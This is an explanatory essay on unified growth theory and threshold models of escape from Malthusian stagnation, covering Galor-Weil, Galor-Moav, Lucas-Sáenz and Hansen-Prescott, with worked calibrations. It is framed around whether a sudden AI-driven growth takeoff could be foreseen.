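# Threshold and unified growth models: long hidden accumulation of knowledge, sudden growth, and what they imply for foreseeing an AI takeoff

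## Flat incomes before growth, and two ways out of a poverty trap

Unified growth theory is a branch of economics that uses one set of equations to explain why living standards hardly changed for most of history and why they then began to rise and kept rising. Thomas Malthus's 1798 account of population fits only the long stagnation, and the growth models that economists built after the Second World War fit only the industrial economies of the twentieth century. A unified model has to produce both conditions, and the takeoff between them, with the same equations. Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, brought the name into general use in 2005. In unified models, the forces behind the takeoff build up for centuries before they have much visible effect on incomes, so the theory is relevant to whether anyone could foresee a comparable jump in growth caused by AI.

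Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, estimates that the world's population rose about 400-fold in the 12,000 years between the first farming and the first factories, from some 2.4 million people to nearly a billion. Technology advanced from stone tools to the steam engine in that time, yet a fifteenth-century English farmer lived much as a shepherd in Jericho had at the dawn of agriculture. Over the last two centuries, income per head has risen about fourteen-fold worldwide and life expectancy has more than doubled. Population grew by an average of about 0.05 per cent a year over the 12,000 years, and income per head has grown by about 1.3 per cent a year over the last 200.

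### Why better technology produced more people

Galor and Weil, in *From Malthusian Stagnation to Modern Growth*, reduce Malthus's argument to two assumptions. Some factor of production, usually land, is in fixed supply, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. And population grows faster when people live better, because more children are born and fewer people die young. Write T for land, L for population, A for technology and y for income per head. Then a simple version runs:

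y = (A × T / L)^α, with α between 0 and 1

Population L grows when income y is above some level y\*, shrinks when y is below it, and stays constant at y\*. So if technology A rises, y rises and L grows until A × T / L is back where it was. Doubling A therefore doubles L and leaves income at y\*. Births and deaths balance at y\*, which can be well above what a person needs to survive.

To illustrate the timing, suppose 1,000 people have an income of 100 each, α is one half, and each successive 10 per cent of income above 100 adds about 0.2 percentage points to yearly population growth. If technology then doubles overnight, income jumps to 141 and population begins to grow at about 0.7 per cent a year. People living through the first decades would have called this prosperity. After 70 years there are some 1,400 people with 119 each, and after 140 years some 1,700 with 109. Population eventually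 settles at 2,000, with income back at 100 each.

Real technology improved gradually rather than in jumps. If A grows steadily at 0.05 per cent a year, population must grow at the same rate to keep pace, and in the example it does so once income per head is 2.5 per cent above its old level. If the rate of technical progress then doubles, income per head settles 5 per cent above the old level, a one-time rise of two or three per cent. Economists call a variable like the rate of technical progress latent because it changes during the stagnation and prepares the takeoff but has little or no effect on income in the meantime.

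Ordinary fluctuations were far larger than that. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the later survey, reports that the Black Death cut England's population from about 6 million to about 3.5 million in 1348 and 1349. Real wages tripled over the next 150 years, then fell back close to their level before the plague by the 1560s as population recovered. Malthus would have expected wages to rise and then fall, but the initial deaths can explain only part of the rise. Even with α at its maximum of 1, the formula implies that they would raise income by only about 70 per cent. In China, by contrast, technology improved and population grew from 103 million in 1500 to 381 million in 1820, while income per head was roughly 600 dollars (in 1990 prices) at both dates.

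### Three regimes

Galor and Weil divide economic history into three regimes, according to whether income per head is growing and whether higher income speeds up or slows down population growth. In the Malthusian regime, income is roughly constant and higher income speeds up population growth. In the post-Malthusian regime, higher income still has this effect, but technology improves fast enough for income to rise along with population. In the modern growth regime, income rises steadily and higher income slows population growth.

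World averages show the middle phase. Between 1500 and 1820 income per head grew by 0.05 per cent a year and population by 0.27 per cent, according to the estimates Galor uses. From 1820 to 1870 the rates were 0.53 and 0.4 per cent, and from 1870 to 1913 they were 1.3 and 0.8 per cent. Western Europe left this phase in the late nineteenth century. Most poorer regions entered it later and left it only in the second half of the twentieth.

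The middle phase ends with the demographic transition, the lasting fall from high to low birth and death rates. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, though in France it had been falling since early in the nineteenth century. This decline is hard to explain with Malthusian theory, under which parents should have had more children because they were richer than ever.

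Unified growth theory took its answer from Gary Becker, an economist then at Columbia University. In 1960 Becker proposed treating children much as economists treat durable goods, which a household can buy in greater number or in better quality. Parents choose between having more children and investing more in each one, a choice known as the quantity-quality trade-off. Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, a history of the theory, notes that Becker illustrated the point with Chevrolets and Cadillacs, and expected rich families to spend their extra income mainly on quality.

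In Galor's version, the trigger is instead faster technical change, which raises the value of schooling because educated people cope better with unfamiliar methods. Rising income lets parents afford more children, while the rising return to schooling leads them to spend more money and time educating each child. The income effect is stronger at first, so families grow. Once technology advances fast enough, the schooling effect is stronger and families shrink. With fewer births, population growth no longer uses up the gains from technology. Schooling in England and Wales fits this sequence. Galor and Weil give an average of 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05, 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

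### Getting over a barrier that stays in place

None of this explains how an economy leaves the Malthusian regime. A stable resting point pulls an economy back after a disturbance, good or bad, and economists call it a poverty trap when income there is low. Growth theory has offered two ways out. The older one is a push large enough to move the economy beyond that pull.

It appears in Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, in a short passage that Le Fur says readers can easily miss. Let k be capital per worker, s the share of income that people save, f(k) output per worker and n(k) the growth rate of population. Then

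change in k = s × f(k) − n(k) × k

The first term is new capital, and the second is the capital needed to keep a growing workforce equally equipped. Solow usually held n constant. If n rises with income over some range and later levels off and falls, the two terms can be equal at two values of k. The lower value is stable and the upper one is unstable. If k is slightly below the upper value, the economy slides back into poverty, and if k is slightly above it, capital and income keep rising. Small additions to capital therefore have no lasting effect, but a burst of investment large enough to raise k above the upper value can start self-sustaining growth.

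In the same year, Nelson (1956), in *A Theory of the Low-Level Equilibrium Trap in Underdeveloped Economies*, worked out when such a trap exists. He compared the growth rates of total income and population at each level of income per head. Near subsistence, both are close to zero. If a little extra income then speeds up population growth more than production growth, income per head falls back and the economy is trapped. But population growth has a ceiling, because past a certain income more money hardly lowers the death rate. The barrier is the higher income at which production can begin to outgrow population. Nelson measured the strength of the trap by the distance between the trapped income and the barrier. He argued that a trap is likely when population growth responds strongly to income, little extra income is invested, spare land is scarce and production methods are inefficient. Foreign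 aid too small to reach the barrier would only increase the population.

Rosenstein-Rodan (1957), in *Notes on the Theory of the "Big Push"*, reached a similar conclusion with hardly any demography. If a shoe factory hires a hundred unemployed workers, their wages are new income, but they will not spend all of it on shoes. The factory may therefore fail for lack of customers, so a prudent investor stays away. If ten thousand workers are hired across a hundred factories and farms that make most of what workers buy, they become one another's customers. Each investment is profitable only if the others go ahead too. Power and transport must also be in place first, and they require a large minimum investment. Rosenstein-Rodan gave illustrative figures of 20 million dollars for the factories and another 60 to 80 million for the infrastructure, and argued that foreign trade reduces the minimum but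 does not remove it. The paper quotes a comparison with an aircraft, which must reach a certain ground speed before it can take off.

Three decades later, Becker, Murphy and Tamura (1994) placed the barrier in education. In *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth*, first published in 1990, they assume that education pays better when human capital (the skills and knowledge that people carry) is already plentiful, since teaching uses educated people. Where nobody has any schooling, the return to it is low. Wages are low too, so time spent on children costs little and families are large, and in the model parents with many children give less weight to the future of each. The return on schooling is then lower than parents require, so they do not invest. Above a certain stock of human capital, the return exceeds what they require, and their investment encourages further investment.

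Azariadis and Drazen (1990), in *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development*, also obtain several stable states from human capital, but because the returns to accumulating it increase for society as a whole. They wanted to explain why countries with access to similar technology do not converge, which is a different question from Malthus's. The list of possible traps has since grown long. Azariadis, in *The Economics of Poverty Traps Part One*, includes subsistence consumption, distorted trade in intermediate goods and fertility that depends on economic conditions.

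In all these models the threshold stays fixed, and growth takes off when something outside the model pushes the economy past it. Becker and colleagues accept this. They name better uses of coal, improved rail and ocean transport and freer trade among the events that helped start growth in the West, and attribute Western primacy partly to the lucky timing of such changes. Temporary luck is enough if it lasts until human capital has passed the threshold, and a disaster that kills the educated can undo the gain. Someone who knew the model perfectly in 1700 could have worked out how far England was from the threshold, but not when a lucky change would happen.

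### Removing the trap itself

The second way out is gradual change that removes the low resting point itself. John Buttrick described it in a 1958 note on Solow's model, which Le Fur recovered for the history of the theory. In Le Fur's summary, lower fertility would shift the population curve down, and slow changes in technology or culture, such as the thrift that historians often associate with the Protestant Reformation, would gradually raise the savings curve. Once the savings curve is above the population curve at all low incomes, the low resting point disappears and the economy starts to grow from where it is. Buttrick preferred this explanation to a sudden arrival of capital because it "does not require any special set of fortuitous and exogenous events". Nelson had made a similar point in 1956, remarking that changes in social structure might weaken or perhaps eliminate the trap, but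 the paper was mainly about getting countries over the barrier.

Mathematicians call such an event a bifurcation: a change in the number or stability of a system's resting points as one quantity slowly varies. The simplest example has a single visible variable x and a slow hidden one, m:

change in x = m + x²

When m is −1, there are two resting points, a stable one at x = −1 and an unstable one at x = +1. The first way out is a shock that raises x by more than 2 while m stays at −1. The second is a gradual rise in m. At m = −0.25 the resting points are at −0.5 and +0.5, and at m = −0.01 they are at −0.1 and +0.1. They meet at m = 0. When m is above zero there are no resting points, so x rises wherever it starts.

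The two ways out can work together, though discussions of the theory tend to overlook this. As m rises, the barrier gets lower, so a shock too small to end the trap in one century may be large enough in the next. In this simple example, x also drifts up from −1 towards 0 before the trap ends, which is a visible sign that the escape is approaching. Income per head may show a similar sign, depending on how firmly population growth holds it down, and the growth models differ on that.

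### Why theorists chose the second way

Buttrick's idea had little effect for almost forty years, partly because economists divided the subject between two fields. Roy Harrod, one of the founders of modern growth theory, had argued in 1948 that economists could take population as given for industrial countries, and most growth theorists did so. They left stagnation to development economists, many of whom distrusted formal models. Walt Rostow, the economic historian who coined "take-off" in 1956 for a period of two or three decades in which growth becomes more or less automatic, shared this distrust. A few people kept working between the two fields. In 1964 Sho-Chieh Tsiang published a model whose three stages resemble the three regimes that Galor and Weil later defined, but a survey of growth theory that year gave such work only a short subsection.

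Economists also lacked a theory of why families become smaller as they grow richer. Solow and Nelson assumed a population curve of the shape they needed. Becker's work on the family supplied a theory, but it entered growth models slowly. In the 1970s and 1980s it appeared mostly in studies of the best rate of population growth. In his 1987 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Becker called for joining Malthus to modern growth theory. His paper with Murphy and Tamura came out of a conference the following year. Its model had a poor state with large families and a rich state with small ones, but an economy needed a shock to move from one to the other. Robert Lucas, who had helped revive growth theory in the 1980s, lectured on the industrial revolution at Yale in 1996 and admitted that he had no model in which an economy would make this move on its own.

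By then the historical record had made the shock hard to believe in. If a single event had pushed the economy out of the trap, productivity and income should have jumped. Galor cites 1992 work by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, which found that productivity rose gradually through the Industrial Revolution. Income growth also picked up gradually. In Western Europe income per head grew by about 0.1 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700, by 0.2 per cent from 1700 to 1820 and by 0.95 per cent from 1820 to 1870. Population growth fell relative to the growth of total output, from two thirds of it before 1820 to 40 per cent over the next fifty years and about 20 per cent between 1929 and 1990. Galor also thinks it doesn't help to call technology itself the shock, because inventors and firms produced the new techniques step by step, as part of the process that a theory is meant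 to explain.

This left a mathematical puzzle. A gradual escape from a stable equilibrium is close to a contradiction, since the economy should be pulled back after each small step away. Galor's answer is that the size and make-up of the population and the pace of invention were changing while income stood still, and at some threshold the Malthusian equilibrium vanished. The economy could then leave quickly but without a jump. Galor compares this to a kettle on a steady flame, where the water looks calm for a long time and then boils. He calls the passage from stagnation to growth a phase transition, the term physicists use for changes such as boiling. But the comparison makes the change seem easier to foresee than it was, because anyone can measure the temperature of the water in a kettle, and people know the boiling point from having boiled water before.

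The argument from gradualness is strong against a single enormous shock but weaker against a modest push over a low barrier, because an economy that has only just crossed the barrier changes slowly at first. In the example above, with m at −1, x changes at a rate of only 0.02 when it is 1.01, compared with 3 when it is 2. A historian looking at the first generations after such a crossing would also see gradual growth. But a modest push is enough only if the barrier is already low or the economy is already close to it, and a theory that relies on such a push still needs to be accompanied by an explanation of how that situation arose. For an economy that had been near subsistence for thousands of years, the explanation would probably have to include some slow change of the kind Buttrick had in mind.

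In 1998 Galor and Weil circulated a model with such a change built in, and they published it in 2000. In their version, the quantity that builds up is population, and its growth is visible.

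## The Galor-Weil model, in which population speeds up technology until schooling pays

Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth*, first drafted in 1997, centers on a feedback loop. More people produce more ideas, faster technical change makes schooling worthwhile, and educated people speed up technical change further. Each generation of parents decides how many children to have and how much to educate them, and over time these decisions remove the Malthusian equilibrium.

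### Land, time and children

People in the model live for two periods, childhood and parenthood, and for simplicity each has only one parent. They produce a single good from land and labour. The earlier formula for income per head gains one term, h, for human capital per worker:

y = (A × T / L)^α × h^(1−α)

Here y is what a person would earn by working all the time. Galor and Weil leave out machinery and landownership because including them would make the mathematics intractable. They argue that adding capital would not change the qualitative results.

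A parent divides one unit of time between work and children. Parents care about their own consumption and their children's total earning power, which is the number of children times what each can earn. Consumption cannot fall below a subsistence level. A well-off parent gives a fixed share of time, γ, to children. A poor parent must first work long enough to earn subsistence, and gives children only the time left over. A higher wage therefore lets poor parents spend fewer hours on survival and have more children. This is Malthus's link between income and population growth. It ends once income passes a certain level, because parents then give children the share γ however rich they become.

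Each child takes a fraction τ of the parent's time, plus an amount e if the parent educates the child. The number of children is the total time spent on them divided by τ + e, so more time educating each child means fewer children.

### Why parents at first choose no schooling

In the model, a child's human capital depends on education and on g, the growth of technology from one generation to the next. Faster technological change lowers human capital by making old skills obsolete, and education reduces the loss. Galor and Weil took the idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who wrote about traditional farming in 1964. When methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and formal schooling adds little. Parents' knowledge is less useful if methods keep changing, and children then benefit from being able to judge new techniques.

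Suppose an unschooled child takes 15 per cent of a parent's time. Schooling that takes another 1.5 per cent raises the time each child takes by a tenth, so the parent will have about 9 per cent fewer children. The parent gains only if schooling raises each child's earning power by more than a tenth. Galor and Weil assume it would not if technology stood still. As technology changes faster, an unschooled child is worse equipped and a little education helps more. At some critical rate of change, the gain in earning power just offsets having fewer children. Parents choose no schooling below that rate, and above it they choose more schooling as technology changes faster.

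Income does not affect this decision. A richer parent may have more children but educates each of them more only if technology is also changing faster, so a rich country with static technology would have no schools.

### From one resting point to three, and back to one

The model closes with an equation for technology:

g = g(e, L)

Technical progress is faster when the working generation is better educated or larger. A larger population produces more new ideas, offers a bigger market for them and spreads them faster. Some progress occurs even if nobody is educated.

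If we hold population fixed for now, education today determines how fast technology will grow, and that growth determines how much education parents give the next generation. A resting point of this loop is a level of education and a rate of technology growth that stay the same from one generation to the next.

A small population has only one such pair, with no education and slow progress. Even if one generation somehow received schooling, it would be too small to produce enough new technology to make schooling worthwhile for its children, and education would fall back to zero. A medium-sized population has three such pairs. The old resting point still exists, but an educated population can now sustain its education through its own inventions. Between these two stable states lies an unstable one, which acts as a barrier, so an economy that begins without education stays without it. When the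 population is large enough that even uneducated people produce new technology at the critical rate, the barrier meets the low resting point and both disappear. Parents begin to educate their children, which speeds up technology, and the next generation of parents responds to the faster change by educating their children more.

Population plays the role that m had in the simple example of a bifurcation, except that it changes within the model, because better technology allows the population to grow. During the stagnation, each improvement feeds a few more people, who make the next improvement come slightly sooner.

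The low state also gives less warning than the one in that example, where x drifted upwards before the trap ended. Here, education stays at exactly zero until the threshold. Before then, an observer would see hardly any change in schooling or wages, but would see population and invention speed up.

In a medium-sized population, a large enough burst of education or invention could also carry the economy over the barrier early. Galor and Weil acknowledge this but leave it aside, because they want to show that the economy can escape without a shock.

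After the threshold, births first rise with income and then fall as parents choose more schooling for their children. The fall begins once people are comfortably above subsistence, because extra income then no longer frees more time for raising children. The model doesn't predict where population growth will settle. If it settles above zero, education and technology growth keep rising, and if it settles below zero, they decline.

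All of this depends on the assumption that the return to schooling rises with the speed of technical change. Galor and Weil consider an alternative in which it rises with the level of technology. Even an economy with a constant population would then take off eventually, because its technology would keep improving, and the variable to watch would be technology rather than population. They reject this version because it implies that new technology favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution did the opposite in the long run. They also restrict the model to Europe and its offshoots, because population size matters much less for a country that develops today and can import technology.

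### The model with numbers

Galor and Weil drew diagrams and did not simulate the model. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, replaced the general functions with explicit ones and worked out the paths:

h = (e + ρτ) / (e + ρτ + g)

e = the larger of 0 and √(g × τ × (1 − ρ)) − ρτ

next g = (e + ρτ) × (the smaller of θL and a\*)

The symbol ρ is the share of ordinary child-rearing that also teaches the child something, so ρτ is the education a child gets without any schooling. Each extra person adds θ to technical progress, up to a ceiling a\*. The formula for e comes from applying the parents' comparison of costs and gains to the formula for h.

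One period is 20 years. Lagerlöf sets τ at 0.15, partly because one estimate put American spending on children in 1992 at 14.5 per cent of national output. In the modern economy, education takes 7.5 per cent of output and population is constant, so each parent has one child and γ must be 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225. Land's share of output, α, is 0.4. A modern income growth rate of about 2.4 per cent a year then implies that ρ is about 0.88 and a\* is 11.42. With θ equal to 1, schooling begins when population reaches ρ / (1 − ρ), or 7.28. Lagerlöf starts the population at 5 per cent of that level.

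The table follows from these values. Human capital is 1 if technology stands still.

| Stage | Population, % of threshold | Technology growth per generation | Same, per year | Schooling, % of a parent's time per child | Human capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 4.8% | 0.23% | 0 | 0.73 |
| Technology growth equals the fastest possible population growth | 52 | 50% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Schooling begins | 100 | 96% | 3.4% | 0 | 0.12 |
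| Population no longer adds to progress | 157 | 236% | 6.3% | 7.5 | 0.08 |

Technology growth rises twentyfold before schooling begins, and only about two and a half times afterwards. At the threshold, technology growth becomes more responsive to population, without a sudden jump in the growth rate. Below the threshold, a 10 per cent larger population makes technology grow 10 per cent faster. Above it, the same increase makes technology grow 21 per cent faster once education has adjusted. An observer who could measure technology growth would have seen most of the acceleration before the threshold.

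The figure of twenty comes from the model's chosen starting point and is not a finding about history. Without schooling, technology growth is proportional to population, so a start at 5 per cent of the threshold requires a twentyfold rise to reach it, and a start at 1 per cent would require a hundredfold rise. Lagerlöf chose 5 per cent because it produces about 30 generations of stagnation, or 600 years, and notes that a lower start delays the takeoff without changing its shape. The calibration therefore can't explain why growth began when it did.

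The location of the threshold is just as hard to estimate. It depends on ρ / (1 − ρ), which is 5.7 when ρ is 0.85 and 9 when ρ is 0.90. Lagerlöf obtains ρ from education spending and growth in a modern economy. Before the takeoff, an observer with data on population and technology could estimate only the product ρτθ, and many thresholds are compatible with the same product.

### When income starts to rise

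By a simple argument, income per head should start to rise before schooling does. Without schooling, parents in Lagerlöf's version can have at most γ / τ = 1.5 children each, so population cannot grow by more than 50 per cent a generation, or 2 per cent a year. Technology growth reaches that rate when population is 52 per cent of the threshold. From then on, population cannot grow fast enough to offset all the progress, so technology and land per worker must increase.

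But income per head also depends on human capital, and in this version faster change destroys much of it. Suppose population grows from 3.8 to 5.7 in one generation and by another 50 per cent in the next. The gain in technology per worker raises income by 6 per cent, but the loss of human capital lowers it by 18 per cent. Up to the threshold, income per head falls as long as population grows at its maximum rate and nobody goes to school.

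Population grows twentyfold over the approach to the threshold and human capital falls by five sixths, so technology has to improve about 300-fold to keep income at its starting level. These figures are hard to believe as a description of the centuries before 1800. As long as schooling is zero, Lagerlöf's formula also violates Galor and Weil's assumption that faster technical change raises output per worker on balance.

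The simple argument does better in a second calibration, in which Lagerlöf raises the time cost of a child to 0.28 and recalculates the other values. Population can then grow by at most 27 per cent a generation. Income per head begins its lasting rise when population is a little under half of the threshold, well before schooling begins. So incomes can give an early warning in the model, depending on how fast families can grow and how quickly old skills lose their value.

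### Population cycles

In the simulation, population also moves in large cycles throughout the stagnation, which Galor and Weil had not emphasised. Income in the first period is only 18 per cent above subsistence, and parents raise children out of that small margin. A 10 per cent fall in income therefore cuts births from 1 per parent to 0.37, while a 10 per cent rise lifts them to the maximum of 1.5. A population slightly too large for its land has so few children that the next generation is too small. That smaller generation is richer and has more children, which starts the cycle again. Near the resting point, a population 1 per cent too large in one generation is about 1.3 per cent too small in the next, so the swings grow until the limit on births stops them from widening further.

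Lagerlöf counts the cycles in the model's favour, since Europe's population growth fluctuated widely before modern times and has been steadier since. He claims only that epidemics, and probably wars and famines, tend to kill more people where land is scarce, not that the cycles explain the Black Death. The cycles die out after the takeoff because births no longer depend on income.

The size of the cycles, however, depends on the time cost, which nobody knows well. Below about 0.135 the whole population eventually dies out, and at about 0.29 the cycles disappear. Letting adults live for several periods does not remove the cycles. Secure family ownership of land might, since parents would then avoid dividing their plots among too many heirs.

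The cycles make a takeoff harder to foresee. Running the equations forward from Lagerlöf's starting values gives an income per head that swings between roughly 1.1 and 2 times subsistence during the last ten generations before schooling begins, so a run of good decades would have been very weak evidence that a takeoff was near.

The smooth passage through the threshold also depends on the choice of functions. Lagerlöf's version never has three resting points. It has one, where education is zero until the threshold and then rises steadily with population. He remarks that small changes to the functions would bring back Galor and Weil's middle phase, with its two stable states, and would probably make the transition much faster. Education would then have to travel all the way from zero to a high level as soon as the low state vanished, instead of following a resting point that moves gradually.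 The two versions could look almost the same during the stagnation and still differ greatly in how sudden the takeoff is. (Whether the approach leaves statistical traces is a separate matter.)

### When the hidden variable is what parents want

Calling population hidden is odd, since governments can count people. *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav 2000, published in 2002) replaces population with the mix of preferences among parents, which no census records.

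Their model has two types of people. Both want children and want them to do well, but the "quality type" gives more weight to each child's earning power. These parents educate their children even when technology stands still, while the "quantity type" does so only when technology grows faster than a critical rate. Children inherit their parent's type.

Under Malthusian conditions, the quality type ends up with more children than the quantity type, as well as better-educated ones. This is because births depend on income, and the quality type's educated children earn more, which more than covers the cost of schooling the next generation. As their share of the population grows, average education rises and technology improves faster. At a critical share, the low resting point disappears. Technology then improves fast enough for the quantity type to start educating its children too, and growth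 takes off.

Selection reverses once growth has lifted nearly everyone well above subsistence. Income then no longer limits births, so the type that spends less time on each child has more children, and the quality type declines and in the long run disappears. Growth slows somewhat but continues, because the economy is now at the high resting point, which still exists even when the low one reappears.

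The model also offers an explanation for why earlier episodes of progress faded. While the quality type is rare, too few people respond when a burst of invention raises the return to schooling, so education and then technology fall back. As the quality type spreads, the burst needed for a lasting takeoff gets smaller, until none is needed. Galor and Moav suggest that Greco-Roman technology came before the quality type was common enough to sustain it. This explanation is hard to test because the failed takeoff is itself the main evidence that the quality type was rare.

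Galor and Moav argue that selection did not favor the quality type much earlier because hunter-gatherer bands shared food and childcare, so parents who invested in their own children gained little. The quality type gained its advantage only with farming and its stronger family structures. To show that selection can work quickly, they cite England's peppered moths, whose dark form was first recorded in 1848 and had become far more common than the light one in industrial areas by the end of the century. The mechanism need not be genetic. Collins points out in *The intergenerational transmission of economic development* that a footnote by Galor and Moav allows for parents passing on their preferences through culture.

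Collins, Baer and Weber (2013), in *Economic Growth and Evolution*, simulated the model and obtained a long stagnation followed by a takeoff. Collins's blog post of the same title reports that technology growth jumps around the 45th generation and that the quality type never reaches 5 per cent of the population. If this is roughly right, the quality type's share, which prepared the takeoff, moved by less than five percentage points over the whole period. Even someone who knew the theory and could survey parents' preferences would have needed a very good survey to detect the change. Later researchers could not recover it from living populations either, because the mix of types returns to what it was.

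Growth in the simulation is also fragile. The three researchers added a third type that cares even less about education. It stays rare during the stagnation, but after the takeoff it has the most children and grows to over 90 per cent of the population. Education collapses, technical progress stops and income eventually returns to subsistence. No second takeoff follows, because this type responds to better technology only by having more children. Collins suggests that the model may be wrong, that human preferences may not vary that much, or that modern growth may be temporary.

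He also doubts that the model describes what happened. He expects that selection for traits that make people productive mattered at least as much as selection for how people weigh having more children against educating them. And he sees no evolutionary reason why the people in the model should consume more than they need, since those who spent everything else on children would come to dominate the population.

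His most damaging point is that an effect of population size on invention would help to protect growth from the third type, but could also start the takeoff without any selection, as it does in Galor and Weil's model. Galor and Moav deliberately left this effect out so that the takeoff would depend on selection alone. Their paper can therefore show only that selection could have been sufficient, not that it was necessary.

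### A threshold in income

Robert Lucas, who had no model of the escape in 1996, worked on one until his death, and his co-author Luis Felipe Sáenz completed it. In *The Global Industrial Revolution* (Lucas and Sáenz, 2025), parents have preferences much like those in Galor and Weil's model, but they start investing in their children when they can afford it, not when technology changes fast. Population size has no effect on invention. Traditional technology, which uses land and unskilled labour, begins to improve at a steady rate that the model does not explain.

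Parents at subsistence would like to educate their children but need all their working time to feed them. They begin to invest when

A × x^α > η / β

where x is land per head, α is again 0.4, and η and β are the weights parents give to the number of children and to their human capital. Better technology raises the left-hand side, and the population growth that follows lowers it by reducing land per head. Technology has to win this race. If it improves too slowly, income rises a little, population growth catches up, and income levels off below the threshold for good. In this model, then, slow progress can continue for ever without causing a takeoff.

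Lucas and Sáenz fit the model to Britain in periods of 60 years. Their values for η and β, 0.112 and 0.099, put the threshold 13 per cent above the starting level of 1. If technology improved by 4 per cent per period, income would settle about 10 per cent higher and the economy would stay trapped. It would escape if technology improved by more than roughly 5 per cent per period, or 0.08 per cent a year. Lucas and Sáenz assume that technology improved by 47 per cent per period from 1640, or 0.65 per cent a year, so families cross the threshold within the first period. The timing of the British takeoff in this calibration therefore depends on the acceleration of 1640, which the model does not explain.

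The model's fit to other British data is mixed. In the model, births rise until about 1820 and then fall, as they did in Britain, but they fall below replacement about one period too early. The model also has every worker in traditional production until 1820, when less than 40 per cent of British workers were still in agriculture.

Human capital in this model is an unusually pure latent variable. Parents invest in it because they value it for its own sake, and it adds nothing to output in traditional production. It does raise output with a modern technology, which is available from the beginning but pays less than farming while human capital is low. Skills can therefore accumulate for generations without affecting output, until they are high enough for people to start using the modern technology.

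## The Hansen-Prescott model, in which a technology stays unused until it is profitable

An earlier and simpler model, with no schooling or decisions about family size, also centres on a modern technology that exists but is not yet profitable. In *Malthus to Solow* (1998, final version 2002), Hansen and Prescott let firms choose between two ways of making the same good, only one of which needs land. Both are available from the start, but firms use only the one that needs land for most of history, and growth begins when the other becomes profitable.

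### Two methods, one good

The old method, which Hansen and Prescott picture as family farms, combines capital K, labour L and land T. The new method, which they picture as factories, uses only capital and labour:

old output = A × K^φ × L^μ × T^α, with φ + μ + α = 1

new output = B × K^θ × L^(1−θ)

A and B are the productivity of the two methods, and the exponents are the shares of output that go to each input. Doubling capital and labour doubles a factory's output but less than doubles a farm's, because the amount of land stays the same. If land's share α is 0.3, the farm's output rises by only 62 per cent.

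Some farming is always profitable, because the first few workers on empty land each produce a great deal. But a factory's cost per unit is the same at any scale, so at given wages and capital costs, either all factories lose money or starting one is worthwhile.

To find out which, let w be the wage and r the rental price of capital. A factory that wants the most output for its money spends a share θ of its budget on capital and the rest on labour. A budget of C then buys θC/r of capital and (1−θ)C/w of labour. Putting these amounts into the second formula gives the output, and dividing C by that output gives the cost of one unit:

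unit cost = (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ) / B

The good sells for a price of 1, so factories are profitable when

B > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends on what labour and capital cost in an economy that still uses only the old method. If B is half the threshold, each unit costs twice what it sells for and nobody builds a factory. Once B is above the threshold, each firm can profit by switching even if no others do, unlike Rosenstein-Rodan's shoe factory, which had to wait for others.

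### Why stagnation ends by itself

Before the switch, the economy is Malthusian, so after each improvement in the old method, the population grows until wages return to their earlier level. The rental price of capital also settles at a constant level. The threshold is therefore constant in the long run, and B, the new method's productivity, eventually exceeds it however slowly B grows. The new method doesn't have to improve faster than the old one.

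Nothing else about the economy changes at that moment, including people's preferences, government policies and the exponents in the two formulas. Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable" and contrast their model with that of Becker and colleagues, which needs an outside change to move the economy from one state to the other. Hansen and Prescott's model also doesn't require people's tastes to shift from food to manufactures as they grow richer, because both methods make the same good. An earlier, similar model by the economist John Laitner required assumptions of that kind.

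After the switch, firms use both methods, and competition keeps factories at zero profit. The two sides of the condition are then equal, so wages and the price of capital must on the whole rise as B rises. Higher income still makes population grow faster. But the extra workers no longer have to crowd onto the same land, because factories can employ them without a fall in productivity, so population growth now mainly moves people out of farming.

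The industrial revolution is "inevitable" only if two conditions hold. B must keep growing until it passes the threshold, because a method whose productivity levelled off just below it would never be used. Institutions must also allow firms to adopt what is profitable. Hansen and Prescott accept that policy could hold B down and so delay or prevent an industrial revolution. They suggest this as a possible reason why England industrialised before China, even though China's stock of usable knowledge may have been larger.

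### How long the method stays unused

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, simplified the model by leaving out capital and letting population grow at a fixed rate. Their version has an exact formula for the date of adoption, which in words is

years until adoption = ln(required productivity / present productivity) / (growth rate of B − growth rate of income under the old method)

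Under Malthusian conditions income is constant and the last term is zero. Suppose two economies are otherwise identical, and in each the new method has half the productivity it needs to be profitable. If the method improves by 0.2 per cent a year in the first economy, firms there adopt it after ln 2 / 0.002, or about 350 years. If it improves by 0.4 per cent a year in the second, they adopt it after about 175. Until then the two economies have the same output, wages and population. A forecaster with perfect records of all three could not tell the economies apart even in year 150, when one is about 200 years from takeoff and the other about 25.

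The starting level matters as much as the rate of improvement. A method that starts at a quarter of the required productivity and improves by 0.8 per cent a year also becomes profitable after about 175 years. So even after a takeoff, we could not tell from its date alone how productive the method had been earlier.

Latent variables in the other models leave at least some trace, such as a growing population. In the Hansen-Prescott model, the threshold is fairly easy to observe because it depends on wages and the cost of capital. But B, the productivity of the unused technology, is hard to measure because no factory is using the technology yet.

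### The original calibration

Hansen and Prescott used periods of 35 years. England's population grew by about 0.3 per cent a year before 1800, so they set the old method to improve by 3.2 per cent per period, just enough to keep income constant as the population grew. For the new method they chose 51.8 per cent per period, which in the long run produces the growth of about 2 per cent a year that rich countries had after the Second World War.

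Hansen and Prescott applied this second rate before adoption as well as after it. The unused method therefore becomes eight times as productive over the 175 years before the takeoff, while the method in use improves by 17 per cent. They used a growth rate from the late twentieth century for progress in the seventeenth and eighteenth, and did not use any data from those earlier centuries to choose it.

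Hansen and Prescott based their population curve on figures that Lucas collected. Population growth rises with living standards until people are twice as well off as in the Malthusian state, at which point the population doubles every 35 years. The growth rate then falls, reaching zero when living standards are 18 times the Malthusian level.

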